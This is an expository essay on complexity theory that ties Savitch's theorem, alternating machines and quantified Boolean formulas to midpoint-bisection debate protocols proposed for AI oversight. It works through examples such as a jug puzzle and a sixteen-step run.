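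Take an input of 10^8 bits (12.5 megabytes), a memory of 10^4 bits and a run of 10^16 steps, so that ε is 1/2 and the number of steps is n^2. If Alice names about 10^4 configurations per round, four rounds are enough, since (10^4)^4 = 10^16, but each of her statements is as long as the input. Wehar (2025), in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, shows that the total length of Alice's statements can be much shorter than the input while the number of rounds stays constant. In the example, she could divide the run into 100 parts per round, which would take eight rounds and about 8 million bits in total, less than a tenth of the input. Halving the run each round would take 54 rounds and about 540,000 bits. On a longer input with the same exponents, the first two methods would still take four and eight rounds, but halving would take more than 54.

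This requires sublinear memory. If a configuration were as long as the input, a statement of length O(n) could hold only a fixed number of configurations, and the number of rounds would again grow with log T.

Arora and Barak use a one-round version to prove that no machine solves satisfiability in n^1.1 steps with only n^0.1 memory. They start with a run of n^12 steps that uses n^2 memory. Alice names n^6 configurations, which is n^8 bits, Bob picks the stretch between two consecutive ones, and the judge simulates its n^6 steps, so the debate takes time n^8. If a machine could solve satisfiability within the stated limits, slightly weaker bounds would hold for everything a nondeterministic machine can do in linear time, and n^10 nondeterministic steps would fit into n^12 ordinary steps with n^2 memory. The debate reduces this to n^8, and removing Bob's move, under the same assumption, raises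 it to n^9.6. Then n^9.6 nondeterministic steps could do the work of any n^10, which contradicts a theorem that more time lets nondeterministic machines solve more problems.

When T is polynomial, the debate saves the judge time but doesn't let her reach any answer she couldn't have reached alone. Bob can steer the debate in only polynomially many ways, one for each step of the run. Pollett and Miles use this to show that the problems in question all lie in NP, even if the machine is nondeterministic, because one can guess Alice's replies and go through all of Bob's choices. For a run of 2^60 steps, this would mean checking 2^60 possibilities.

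A fixed number of rounds is probably not enough for runs of exponential length. With T = 2^n and n^c parts per round, splitting takes n/(c log n) rounds, which grows with n. Cleverer statements from the debaters are unlikely to help, because debates with a fixed number of rounds solve only problems in the polynomial hierarchy. Arora and Barak point out that if the hierarchy contained all of PSPACE, it would collapse, meaning that every level above some fixed one would be the same. They conjecture that it does not collapse.

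## Savitch's theorem and its midpoint recursion

The halving in midpoint bisection comes from a theorem about memory. Savitch (1970), in *Relationships between nondeterministic and deterministic tape complexities*, proved that a deterministic machine can do anything a nondeterministic machine can do if it has the square of the memory. In the usual notation,

NSPACE(s) ⊆ DSPACE(s²),

where NSPACE(s) is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory O(s), DSPACE(s) is the corresponding class for deterministic machines, and s may grow with the length n of the input.

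The theorem requires s to be at least log n, because a machine needs about log n bits to record which symbol of the input it is reading. The input itself sits on a separate read-only tape, which does not count as memory. Many textbook versions, including the one in Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011), also require s to be space-constructible, which means that a machine can compute s(n) using O(s(n)) memory. Ordinary bounds such as log n and n² meet this condition. The abstract of Savitch's paper doesn't mention it, and a simulating machine can do without it by trying s = 1, 2, 3, ... until it accepts or determines that the original machine never uses more memory than the current s.

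The square of a polynomial is a polynomial, so a problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in polynomial memory is already in PSPACE. No deterministic simulation with only polynomial overhead is known for time. Katz wrote in 2011 that theorists believed nondeterminism gives a huge, perhaps exponential, advantage there. That belief is now in some doubt. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that for some problems no method is much faster than trying nearly every answer. According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, a paper from November 2026, also concerns time. Savitch's bound on memory holds whether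 or not these claims are correct.

### The recursive procedure

The proof consists of a procedure, REACH(u, v, t), that determines whether a nondeterministic machine can get from configuration u to configuration v in at most t steps, where t is a power of two.

1. If t = 1, answer "yes" if u = v or if one allowed step leads from u to v. Otherwise answer "no".
2. If t is larger, go through every configuration m in turn. Call REACH(u, m, t/2) and, if the answer is "yes", call REACH(m, v, t/2). If that answer is also "yes", answer "yes" and stop.
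3. If no m gives two "yes" answers, answer "no".

The procedure is correct because a path of at most t steps has a configuration on it that is at most t/2 steps from each end, and two paths of at most t/2 steps join into one of at most t. To decide whether the machine accepts, the simulator calls REACH with the starting configuration, the single accepting configuration and a t at least as large as the number of configurations. This t is large enough because any longer path visits some configuration twice, and cutting out the loop shortens it.

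Each call stores u, v, the m it is currently trying and which half it is working on, which takes 3S + 1 bits if a configuration has S bits. The calls are nested log₂ t deep, and log₂ t is proportional to S when t is about 2^S, so the total is O(S²). This bound depends on the two halves using the same memory in turn. When REACH(u, m, t/2) finishes, the procedure erases that call's work, keeps the one-bit answer, and starts on the second half in the same cells. If each half had its own memory, the total would double at every level and end up proportional to t.

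With S = 1,000 there are up to 2^1000 configurations, so the calls are nested 1,000 deep. Storing u, v and m for each call takes about 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. The simulator can cut this to about a third by storing only m and one bit per level, to record which half is being checked, for a total of 1,001,000 bits across the 1,000 levels. This is enough because the first u and v, together with the midpoints and chosen halves of the outer calls, determine the ends of every inner interval.

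The recursion is slow. Each call tries up to 2^S midpoints and makes up to two calls for each, so each level multiplies the number of calls by up to 2^(S+1). After S levels there may be 2^(S(S+1)) one-step checks, or 2^O(S²). For S = 1,000, that is 2^1,001,000 checks. An ordinary search starts from u and marks every configuration it can reach. It looks at each configuration once and takes time 2^O(S), but it needs memory for 2^S marks.

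Most of the extra time goes into answering the same questions again, because the procedure doesn't have the space to store earlier answers. A machine with 16 configurations has only 16 × 16 = 256 possible one-step questions ("does a lead to b?"). But for t = 16, the recursion is four levels deep and each call makes up to 32 more, so the procedure may make 32^4 one-step checks, more than a million.

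### Where the idea came from

Lipton (2009), in *Savitch's Theorem*, tells the history from conversations with the people involved, and warns that he may have some details wrong. Savitch was a graduate student of Stephen Cook, and the theorem was his thesis. In 1965 Philip Lewis, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had shown that a machine with log² n memory can recognise any context-free language, a type of language with nested structure that theorists were studying partly because of programming languages. The natural machine for this task keeps a stack that may hold n symbols, but they found a way to keep track of it in much less memory. Savitch saw that he needed their method, without the languages. Cook and Savitch phoned Hartmanis, told him how much they liked the 1965 paper and asked some technical questions. When Hartmanis saw their result, he understood what he had nearly discovered.

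In a 1972 review of the 1965 paper, Savitch called its proof hard to read but added, "The reader with perseverance will be rewarded for his effort." *About the deterministic simulation of nondeterministic (log n)-tape bounded Turing machines* derives the case s = log n of Savitch's theorem as a corollary of the 1965 bound for context-free languages.

Savitch's first version was a two-page conference paper, *Deterministic Simulation of Non-Deterministic Turing Machines* (1969). The 1970 paper also describes computations as routes through mazes. It shows that if any problem separates nondeterministic from deterministic memory classes, then recognising mazes that have a route through them does. Theorists now usually ask the same question about directed graphs, which are sets of points joined by one-way arrows, and look for a route from point s to point t. The configurations of a machine form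 such a graph, with an arrow for each allowed step.

### Turning the search into moves

The condition that REACH tests for t > 1 is

∃m [REACH(u, m, t/2) and REACH(m, v, t/2)].

In a debate, Alice handles the "there exists an m" in this condition by naming m. Bob handles the "and" by choosing which part to challenge, since an "and" is false if either part is false.

| In the procedure | In the debate |
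|---|---|
| Try every configuration m | Alice names one m |
| Require "yes" for both halves | Bob picks one half to dispute |
| Check one step when t = 1 | The judge checks one step |
| Go on to the next m after a "no" | Nothing: Alice cannot take back a midpoint |

Savitch's procedure tries all the midpoints and checks both halves, while the debate follows one midpoint and one half per round. The debate can skip the rest because the debaters know where to look. If Alice has a good midpoint, the others don't matter, and if one half is false, the other half doesn't matter. Bun uses the same game to motivate the usual proof by quantified Boolean formulas. The first player names a point on the alleged path, and the second sends the dispute to the left or right of it.

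Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this argument in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). Their main theorem, about how few bits of a debate a judge has to read, relies on the fact that debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. They cite Irving and colleagues (2018) for this fact and sketch a proof in a footnote, using a "Savich-like" [sic] procedure. In each round, the challenger points to the half of the claimed computation that he says is wrong, until two neighbouring states remain for the judge to check. The sketch doesn't specify who names the midpoint, and it uses a deterministic machine.

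Irving and colleagues limited their simulation game to deterministic machines. REACH, however, was designed for nondeterministic machines, and the debate also works for these when the claim is that the machine *can* reach a given state.

### A debate about a path

Take the puzzle of measuring 4 litres with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug. A move fills a jug, empties it, or pours one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. Write (a, b) for the amounts in the large and the small jug. There are 24 such pairs in whole litres, and from most of them several moves are possible, so this is a small nondeterministic machine. Alice claims that one can get from (0, 0) to (4, 0) in at most eight moves. She has this route in mind:

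(0, 0), (0, 3), (3, 0), (3, 3), (5, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 3), (4, 0).

Alice names (5, 1) as the midpoint, and Bob disputes the second half, from (5, 1) to (4, 0) in at most four moves. She names (1, 0), and he disputes the first half of that stretch. She names (0, 1), and he says that (0, 1) doesn't lead to (1, 0) in one move. The judge pours the small jug into the large one and rules for Alice.

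Alice could have used another route, through (5, 0), (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 2), (5, 2) and (4, 3), which takes only seven moves. She would then have named (0, 2) in the first round. The judge doesn't need to know which route she chose or how many routes exist.

Suppose Alice claims that four moves are enough. This is false, since the shortest route takes seven. If she names (2, 3), Bob disputes the second half, because (2, 3) is two moves from the start (fill the large jug, then pour it into the small one) but five from the goal. If she names (1, 3), he disputes the first half, because (1, 3) is one move from the goal but seven from the start. Bob needs to know how far apart configurations are, and he wouldn't learn that from watching one attempt at the puzzle. He can work out the distances for 24 pairs of numbers, but not by listing 2^1000 configurations.

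A theorem by Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi lets Alice and Bob swap roles, although the roles look unequal here, since Alice needs one path and Bob has to know that there is none. It states that if a nondeterministic machine can recognise the "yes" cases of a problem in memory s (at least log n), another can recognise the "no" cases in memory O(s). Both Katz and Rao (2012), in *Lecture 5 Space*, prove it by counting.

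Suppose the second machine has computed that the first can reach exactly c configurations in at most i steps. To show that the first machine cannot reach v in at most i + 1 steps, it guesses those c configurations in increasing order, guesses a path of at most i steps to each, and checks that none of them is v or leads to v in one step. The order prevents it from listing a configuration twice, and the count c ensures that it has left none out. For every configuration, the machine either guesses a path of at most i + 1 steps or shows in this way that there is none, which gives it the count for i + 1 steps. It starts with a count of 1 for zero steps and erases each count once it has the next.

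An accepting run of the second machine is therefore evidence that no path exists in the first. The run has at most 2^O(s) steps, so Bob could defend it by naming midpoints in O(s) rounds, with Alice picking the halves. This increases the number of rounds and the size of the statements by only a constant factor, but the states Bob names would be lists of counters and guesses, which are harder to relate to the original question than a pair of jugs.

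### Alternating machines

Chandra and colleagues proved in 1981 that the game and the recursion are two forms of the same result. In a debate, Alice's moves correspond to the existential steps of their alternating machines, and Bob's to the universal steps. An alternating machine's running time is the length of one line of play, counting everything the players write and the judge checks.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that if a nondeterministic machine solves a problem in memory S, where S is at least n, then an alternating machine solves it in time O(S²). They describe the technique as similar to Savitch's. The alternating machine writes down the starting configuration and guesses an accepting one. To check that the first leads to the second in at most k steps, it guesses a middle configuration at existential steps, then checks both halves "in parallel" at a universal step. The halving takes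 O(S) levels, and writing the middle configuration takes O(S) steps at each level.

In the other direction, Theorem 3.2 shows that if an alternating machine solves a problem in time T, where T is at least n, a deterministic machine can solve it in memory T, up to a constant factor. The proof uses the same depth-first search that keeps debates within PSPACE. At any point, the deterministic machine stores the current configuration and a string of at most T symbols recording the branch it took at each step.

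Put together, the two theorems give

NSPACE(S) ⊆ ATIME(O(S²)) ⊆ DSPACE(O(S²)),

where ATIME is the class for alternating time. This is Savitch's theorem again, for S of at least n. (Chandra and colleagues extend both theorems down to log n by letting the alternating machine write the address of an input symbol and receive that symbol, so that it doesn't have to scan the whole input.) Applied to the midpoint debate, the depth-first evaluation goes through Alice's midpoints in order and tries both of Bob's replies to each. What it stores at any moment is a partial transcript of the debate, made up of one midpoint and one bit per round. These are the same 1,001 bits per level that REACH needs, so the memory in Savitch's proof is the length of the debate.

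The midpoint method works only when one player can know the path in advance. If the disputed run is itself a long game in which both sides make choices, its state halfway through depends on what the opponent does, so Alice has no single midpoint to name. Alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit can play such games, and Chandra and colleagues show that these machines solve exactly the problems solvable in exponential time. A way of halving every such game would therefore put all of those problems in PSPACE, which theorists don't expect.

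Chandra and colleagues present a theorem of Allan Borodin's about machines that use memory S and switch between the two types of step at most A times. A deterministic machine can simulate them in memory A·S + S². It uses Savitch's procedure for the stretches in which only one side makes choices, and a separate recursion for the changes of turn. As long as A is no larger than S, the memory needed stays within a constant factor of what Savitch's procedure uses.

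### What a deterministic machine gains

REACH does not save memory when the machine is deterministic. If the machine has configurations of 1,000 bits and runs for 2^60 steps, simulating it directly takes little more than 1,000 bits of memory. REACH would need 60 levels of 1,001 bits each, and would spend time trying midpoints that the machine never reaches.

For a deterministic machine, which already uses little memory, the debate shortens the record of the run that a judge would otherwise have to read.

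Running a nondeterministic machine once doesn't settle whether it accepts, because a run with the wrong choices fails even when another run would succeed. Midpoints let a deterministic simulator search all paths in S² memory, and they also let Alice defend one path in about S² bits.

### Whether the square can be improved

As of 2026, nobody has improved Savitch's bound for general machines or proved it optimal. In 2009, Lipton called this one of the biggest embarrassments of complexity theory and admitted he had no approach to suggest. *Collapsing Catalytic Classes* (2025) describes Savitch's theorem as the best known simulation of nondeterminism, and *A Space-space Trade-off for Directed st-Connectivity* (2026) says that improving it, or proving it optimal, would be a major breakthrough.

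Researchers usually work on the graph version of the problem, which is to find a route from s to t among n points. Savitch's procedure does this in O(log² n) memory. A machine with S-bit configurations gives a graph of about 2^S points, so any reduction in memory for graphs would carry over to machines. *A Quantum Time-Space Tradeoff for Directed st-Connectivity* (2025) reports that no known algorithm, classical or quantum, uses less memory than Savitch's. Quantum algorithms have reduced the time from roughly 2^(log² n) to its square root, in the same O(log² n) memory.

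Some special cases have better bounds. If every arrow can also be followed backwards, Omer Reingold's algorithm needs only O(log n) memory. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compares it with Savitch's method, which repeatedly turns a graph of which points are within k steps of each other into one for 2k steps, using O(log n) extra memory each time. Reingold's algorithm uses a weaker form of this operation that needs only a constant amount of extra memory each time. His algorithm doesn't apply to the jug puzzle, because a player who empties 2 litres out of a jug can't get back in one move. For directed graphs with few routes, *Directed st-connectivity with few paths is in quantum logspace* (2024) gives the best classical bound as O(log² n / log log n), slightly less than Savitch's O(log² n).

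Other results save ordinary memory by using catalytic memory, which already holds other data that an algorithm may overwrite as long as it restores everything at the end. For every k up to n, the 2026 trade-off paper gives an algorithm that uses O(log n · log k + log n) ordinary bits and O((n/k) · log² n) catalytic bits. At k = 1, it needs only O(log n) ordinary bits, but more catalytic bits than the graph has points.

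A deterministic machine can simulate a randomized machine with a bounded chance of error in memory s^(3/2), less than the s² that Savitch's theorem gives for nondeterministic machines, and later work has lowered the exponent very slightly. More surprisingly, Williams (2025) proved that a deterministic machine with several tapes that runs for t steps can be simulated in memory O(√(t log t)). The previous best bound, t/log t, had stood for 50 years. The new bound doesn't help with the runs in this debate, because √t is 2^(S/2) when t = 2^S, and the machine needs only S bits anyway. Computational Complexity (2025) lists the nondeterministic version of Williams's result as open.

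With present knowledge, Savitch's S² bound also limits how short a debate about a nondeterministic machine can be. Suppose a protocol settled every such dispute in time S^1.9, counting both players' statements and the judge's final check. By Theorem 3.2, a deterministic machine could evaluate that debate in memory S^1.9, which would improve on Savitch's theorem. So for S of at least n, using fewer than the S² bits of a midpoint debate is at least as hard as improving a bound that has stood since 1970. This argument gives no obstacle for deterministic machines, because they already run in S bits and would gain nothing from a simulation in S^1.9.

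## Comparison with the quantified-formula encoding

Irving and colleagues proved their theorem about PSPACE with quantified Boolean formulas rather than midpoint bisection. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer published the translation from PSPACE problems into such formulas in 1973. Fortnow (2005) notes in *Beyond NP*, a retrospective on Stockmeyer's work, that the 1973 proof uses techniques from Savitch's theorem. The two approaches therefore share an origin, and the debate about the formula is midpoint bisection with longer moves.

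Stockmeyer and Meyer showed that deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for evaluating these formulas would give a fast method for everything in PSPACE. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a debate protocol.

### One step as a formula

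The translation starts with a formula STEP(u, v), which is true when the machine goes from configuration u to configuration v in one step. Its variables are the bits of u and v. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin had independently found a way to write such formulas when they showed that satisfiability is one of the hardest problems in NP.

Each tape cell gets a few bits for its symbol and a few more for whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state. A cell's contents after a step then depend only on the previous contents of that cell and its two neighbours. In Bun's example, where the machine goes from (q7, 3, 10010) to (q3, 4, 10110), the fourth cell receives the head in state q3 because its left neighbour held a 0 and the head in state q7. STEP consists of one such condition per cell, joined by "and", so its length is proportional to S.

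The machine from the sixteen-step debate has no tape and only 17 possible steps, so its STEP can list them: u is 0 and v is 1, or u is 1 and v is 4, and so on up to u is 16 and v is 15. A configuration takes 5 bits, so each entry tests 10 bits and the whole list tests 170.

### Doubling and folding

For longer intervals, the obvious formula copies the condition that REACH tests in Savitch's theorem:

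CLAIM(u, v, t) = ∃m [CLAIM(u, m, t/2) and CLAIM(m, v, t/2)],

where CLAIM(u, v, 1) is STEP(u, v). REACH can check the two halves one after the other in the same memory, but a formula has to contain both. It therefore contains two copies of the formula for t/2, four copies of the formula for t/4, and finally T copies of STEP. For the run of 16 steps this is manageable, with 16 copies of STEP and 15 midpoints. For a run of 2^60 steps with configurations of 1,000 bits, the formula would have more than 10^21 symbols, and nobody could write it down in polynomial time.

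All the quantifiers in this version are "there exists", so Alice sets every variable. Her 15 midpoints are the states at steps 1 to 15. The debate consists of Alice giving the judge the complete record of the run to check step by step.

Folding avoids the second copy by replacing "and" with "for all". "Both 6 and 7 are prime" means the same as "for every n, if n is 6 or 7, then n is prime", and in the longer sentence one test serves for any number of cases. Applied to the two halves of an interval, this gives

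CLAIM(u, v, t) = ∃m ∀a ∀b [if (a, b) is (u, m) or (m, v), then CLAIM(a, b, t/2)].

Each level now contains the formula for t/2 only once. It adds the variables m, a and b, which total 3S bits, and four comparisons between configurations (a with u, b with m, a with m and b with v). This adds O(S) per level over log₂ T levels, so the whole formula has length O(S log T). For a machine that halts within 2^S steps, the length is O(S²), which is polynomial in S. With 1,000-bit configurations and 2^60 steps, the comparisons contain 480,000 symbols, not counting the logical connectives, and STEP appears once.

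*Space-Efficient Bounded Model Checking* (Katz, Hanna and Dershowitz, 2007) compares these two versions with a third. The problem is to determine whether a hardware design can reach a faulty state within k steps, which engineers usually solve with the long formula. The third version lists every state of the run but contains STEP only once, with the condition that for all a and b, if a and b are neighbouring states in the list, then STEP(a, b) holds. All three versions correspond to debates. The lengths below are for the machine with 17 states and count every occurrence of a configuration bit.

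| Formula | Copies of STEP | Length for 16 steps | Length for 2^60 steps | Corresponding debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled | T | 2,720 | 2.0 × 10^20 | Alice writes out the run, the judge checks every step |
| Shared step | 1 | 490 | 2.3 × 10^19 | Alice writes out the run, Bob points to one step |
| Folded | 1 | 330 | 2,570 | Alice names midpoints, Bob picks halves |

A shorter formula is not necessarily easier to solve. Katz and his co-authors ran solvers on thirteen hardware designs from Intel. Ordinary satisfiability solvers solved many of the unrolled formulas, most of them in seconds, but general-purpose solvers for quantified formulas solved almost none of the two shorter kinds. In a larger test of 234 cases, with limits of 300 seconds and one gigabyte of memory, the satisfiability solver solved 184 unrolled formulas, while the general-purpose quantified solvers solved 3 formulas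 of the shared-step kind. A program that Katz and his colleagues wrote for that kind solved 143. It searches the machine's states step by step from the start, so it did well partly by using structure that is hidden in the formula. Solvers have changed since 2007, but they still have to find the midpoints, because folding only shortens the formula.

### The game inside the folded formula

Each level's new variables do not appear in the levels above it, so all the quantifiers can move to the front. For 16 steps, the formula becomes

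∃m1 ∀a1 ∀b1 ∃m2 ∀a2 ∀b2 ∃m3 ∀a3 ∀b3 ∃m4 ∀a4 ∀b4 [if COPY1, COPY2, COPY3 and COPY4, then STEP(a4, b4)].

COPY1 requires (a1, b1) to be one half of the original interval, split at m1. COPY2 requires (a2, b2) to be one half of the interval from a1 to b1, split at m2, and so on.

Alice sets the ∃ variables, so she names a configuration in each round. She wins if the formula in the brackets is true. Bob sets the ∀ variables, so he replies with a pair of configurations. If his pair isn't the two ends of one of the halves, the COPY condition is false, which makes the "if ... then" true, and Alice wins. His only sensible replies are therefore the two he has in midpoint bisection, except that he must write out both ends of the half he disputes. This is the same debate as the one for a judge who can follow only three statements at a time, where Bob also writes out his half in full.

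Bob's 2S bits in each round thus carry one bit of information, and a formula can do without the rest. Let c1 be 0 if Bob disputes the first half in round one and 1 if he disputes the second. After that round, the left end of the interval is m1 if c1 is 1 and stays the same otherwise. The right end is m1 if c1 is 0 and stays the same otherwise. The later rounds work in the same way. Putting these definitions directly into STEP gives

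∃m1 ∀c1 ∃m2 ∀c2 ∃m3 ∀c3 ∃m4 ∀c4 STEP(last left end, last right end).

Each definition uses the previous end only once, so the expression for each bit of an end grows by a fixed amount per round. For a Turing machine, whose STEP contains each bit only a fixed number of times, the formula's length is still O(S log T). The players now make the same moves as in midpoint bisection. Bun's proof needs only a formula of polynomial length, so it works even though Bob's moves there are longer than necessary.

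### The sixteen-step run in both versions

In the debate about the 17-state machine, Alice falsely claimed that 0 becomes 5 in sixteen steps, and Bob traced her error to the step from 12 to 4. With the folded formula, the same debate looks like this:

| Round | Alice sets m | Bob's reply in bisection | Bob sets a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000 (16) | second half | 10000 00101 (16 and 5) |
| 2 | 01101 (13) | first half | 10000 01101 (16 and 13) |
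| 3 | 01100 (12) | second half | 01100 01101 (12 and 13) |
| 4 | 00100 (4) | first half | 01100 00100 (12 and 4) |

In bisection, Alice names four midpoints of 5 bits each and Bob makes four one-bit choices, for a total of 24 bits. The debate about the folded formula takes 60 bits, because each of the four levels has 15 quantified bits. Alice's moves are the same in both debates. The extra bits are all Bob's, because at each level he copies out the two 5-bit endpoints of the half he chooses instead of picking it with one bit.

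Bob can also lose by copying incorrectly. If he changes the last bit in round one and writes 10000 00100, he names the interval from 16 to 4, which is not half of anything Alice claimed. COPY1 is then false, and Alice wins with a wrong answer. If he chose all ten bits at random in each round, he would have to choose one particular pair out of 1,024 four times in a row, a chance of about 1 in a trillion, compared with 1 in 16 for coin tosses in bisection. This matters if debaters learn by playing against each other, as Irving and colleagues propose, because a beginner would almost never make a useful move. The version with one-bit choices removes the problem.

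An honest debater who knows what the variables stand for needs the same knowledge in both games, the machine's real states. But the variables may not be labeled. If the players number the 60 bits in the order of the quantifiers, Alice's second midpoint is variables 16 to 20, and her claim that the machine is at 13 after twelve steps includes the claim that variable 18 is true. A person can ask whether the machine was really at 13, but they need a key to make sense of whether variable 18 should be true, and a general procedure for translating questions into formulas need not supply one.

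### What the judge checks

In bisection, the judge checks one step and needs Bob's choices only to find its two ends. In the debate about the folded formula, she also has to check that Bob copied correctly in every round, because Alice wins if any copy is wrong. With 1,000-bit configurations and 60 rounds, this can take up to 240,000 single-bit comparisons, which is little extra work for a computer but a lot for a person.

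The quantified-formula encoding lets the debaters do most of the checking. The usual method is to add an auxiliary variable for the result of each "and", "or" and "equals" in the formula, and Alice sets these variables at the end. The folded formula for 16 steps has 330 places where a bit occurs, so joining them takes 329 operations, and the debate grows from 60 bits to 389. Bob then names one operation whose result Alice got wrong, or points out that she has marked the whole formula false. Naming an operation takes 9 bits. The judge reads these 9 bits, the operation's two inputs and its result, for a total of 12 bits. In plain bisection she reads 14 bits, made up of Bob's four choices and the 10 bits of the last interval.

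The gap is much wider for large configurations. With S = 1,000 and T = 2^60, a judge reads 2,060 bits in plain bisection, but 23 bits with the quantified-formula encoding if the formula has about a million operations.

Midpoint bisection can end the same way, so this is not really an advantage of formulas. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that this last move works for any debate. If a circuit of m gates can compute the judge's ruling, Alice writes out the value of every gate, Bob names one, and the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. In bisection, a small circuit can also do the judge's work, which is to select the ends of the last interval and check a step. The last move makes the transcript much longer, as it does with formulas.

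### When a step calls an oracle

The midpoint debate and the quantified-formula encoding both depend on writing each step of the machine as a logical formula, which is impossible when a step queries the human-judgement oracle of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that extends the group's 2023 paper, gives an example of why one might want such an oracle. Robert Moses never held elected office, but he drafted laws for New York State in which a few phrases gave him great power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realise how much. If an AI system drafts laws, somebody has to look for phrases like these, and paying expert lawyers to read every draft in full would be very expensive.

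Suppose a law has 1,024 clauses, and a simple machine goes through them asking a lawyer about each: does this clause give someone power that its sponsors would not expect? Its configuration is a pair (k, c), where k is the number of clauses it has checked and c is the number that the lawyer flagged. Alice claims that it ends at (1024, 0). Bob disputes this, and after ten rounds they are left with a single clause, which the lawyer reads. She doesn't have to explain her answer or follow rules that anyone could write down. (A machine this simple would miss clauses that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Finding those takes a machine that asks about combinations.)

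In the formula, STEP would have to express that c goes up by one exactly when the lawyer flags the next clause. Without an oracle, the only general way to write this is to include a table of her answers. Filling in the table takes 1,024 questions, which the debate was meant to avoid. If the machine could ask about any text of 1,000 bits, the table would need 2^1000 rows.

The solution is to add an oracle gate to the language of formulas, a symbol whose value is the oracle's answer to its input bits. Suppose STEP contains a single oracle gate. The unrolled formula has 1,024 copies of STEP, so the judge has to ask the oracle 1,024 questions. The folded formula has only one copy, so the judge asks one question, as in bisection, and folding saves queries as well as length.

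This repair gives up some of the formula's advantages. A gate that takes in a 1,000-bit question is no longer an operation on two bits, so if Bob disputes that gate, the judge has to read the whole question. The formula is also no longer purely logical, which matters for Adi Shamir's theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any fact in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). His proof turns a quantified formula into arithmetic, with multiplication in place of "and" and 1 − x in place of "not x", and the verifier then asks for its value when the variables are numbers other than 0 and 1. An oracle that answers yes-or-no questions about texts is not defined on such inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that the theorem is false when computations may use a black box.

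Midpoint bisection requires only that the judge can carry out a single step, so it works with any oracle. The folded formula also works with any oracle if it includes oracle gates. With either method, the debaters must still predict the lawyer's answers, since Alice cannot name the count at clause 512 without knowing which of the first 512 clauses the lawyer would flag.

### Games, simulations and proofs of hardness

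The formula is much better for questions that are already about a game of limited length, such as whether the first player can force a win at Go on a standard 19 × 19 board with a limit of 400 moves. A move takes 9 bits, since there are 361 points and the option to pass. The formula is "there is a first move such that for every reply there is a third move", and so on, followed by the rules for scoring. Alice and Bob debate it by playing one game of Go, as Irving and colleagues suggest, and the transcript has 3,600 bits. Here Bob's variables are real moves, not copies of something already stated.

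To use midpoint bisection, the players would first need a deterministic machine that answers the question, such as one that searches all possible games. There are up to 362^400 games, or about 2^3,400, so the debate would take at least 3,400 rounds. In each round, Alice would name the game that the search has reached at the midpoint, along with the search's bookkeeping, which adds up to more than 12 million bits over the whole debate. At the end, the judge would learn only whether the machine moved correctly from one position in its search to the next, and she would not see a game between two good players.

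Fortnow explained alternating machines with this kind of game thirteen years before "AI safety via debate". Two players take turns writing bits, and a polynomial-time judge picks the winner.

The limit on the number of moves is essential. Checkers on an N × N board would be PSPACE-complete if the rules limited the number of turns to a polynomial in the board's size. They don't, and in 1984 J. M. Robson showed that the unrestricted game is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. A debate with a polynomial-time judge therefore probably can't determine who wins.

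A long simulation, by contrast, is simpler to debate without the formula. The simulation has one thread and no opponent, so a formula about it has to create a role for Bob, which folding does by letting him choose between two halves. A debate can start with that choice. The judge can then look at two pages and one step, described in whatever form people normally use, and the step may include a question to a person.

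The formula was meant for a different purpose. Meyer and Stockmeyer were studying how hard it is to tell whether a Boolean formula has a shorter equivalent, which led them in 1972 to formulas with a fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all". They wrote, "We do not claim that the languages Bk are natural problems", but expected them to be a useful step towards finding natural problems that are equally hard. The version with any number of alternations has served this purpose well. According to Fortnow, most proofs that a problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE start, directly or indirectly, from quantified formulas, including the proofs for generalised versions of Hex and for the games Geography and Kayles.

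To prove a game PSPACE-hard, one has to build a position that imitates a computation. Imitating a quantified formula is easier, because it takes only a gadget for choosing true or false and another for testing a clause. Stockmeyer and Meyer simplified this further by showing that the problem stays PSPACE-complete when the formula is a list of clauses with three variables each. Midpoint bisection would require a position in which one player can name a whole configuration and the opponent can pick a half, and the gadgets for this would have to do what the folded formula already does.

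## How much the honest debater must compute

The honest debater has to know the machine's real states, whether the debaters name midpoints or set the variables of a formula. Irving and his co-authors gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so their theorem holds no matter how much computation it takes to find those states. In the conference version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption allows protocols in which an honest language model could win only by searching through every possible solution. Midpoint bisection takes much less computation when the machine is deterministic, because each debater has to run the machine only about once.

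### The cost of honest play

Alice needs the final state and one midpoint per round. A single run of T steps passes through all of them, but she can't tell in advance which midpoints she will need, because they depend on Bob's picks. She could store every state, but for 2^40 steps and 1,000-bit states this would take about 137 terabytes. She could store far less by saving the halfway state during her first run and then, after each pick, rerunning the machine from the left end of the disputed half to its middle. These reruns take T/4 steps, then T/8, and so on, for a total of less than T/2.

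The honest debater does better to combine saving states with rerunning steps than to rely on either alone. If she saves one state in every 2^20, she stores 131 megabytes and has every midpoint for the first 20 rounds. After those rounds the dispute is down to 2^20 steps, which she can rerun quickly.

Bob doesn't have to run anything before the debate starts. In round one he runs the machine for T/2 steps and compares the result with Alice's midpoint. In round two he runs it for T/4 steps from the left end of the half he picked, and so on. His total is

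T/2 + T/4 + ... + 2 + 1 = T − 1.

In the sixteen-step debate, this comes to 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 steps. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater runs both halves in every round, which doubles the total to 2T − 2.

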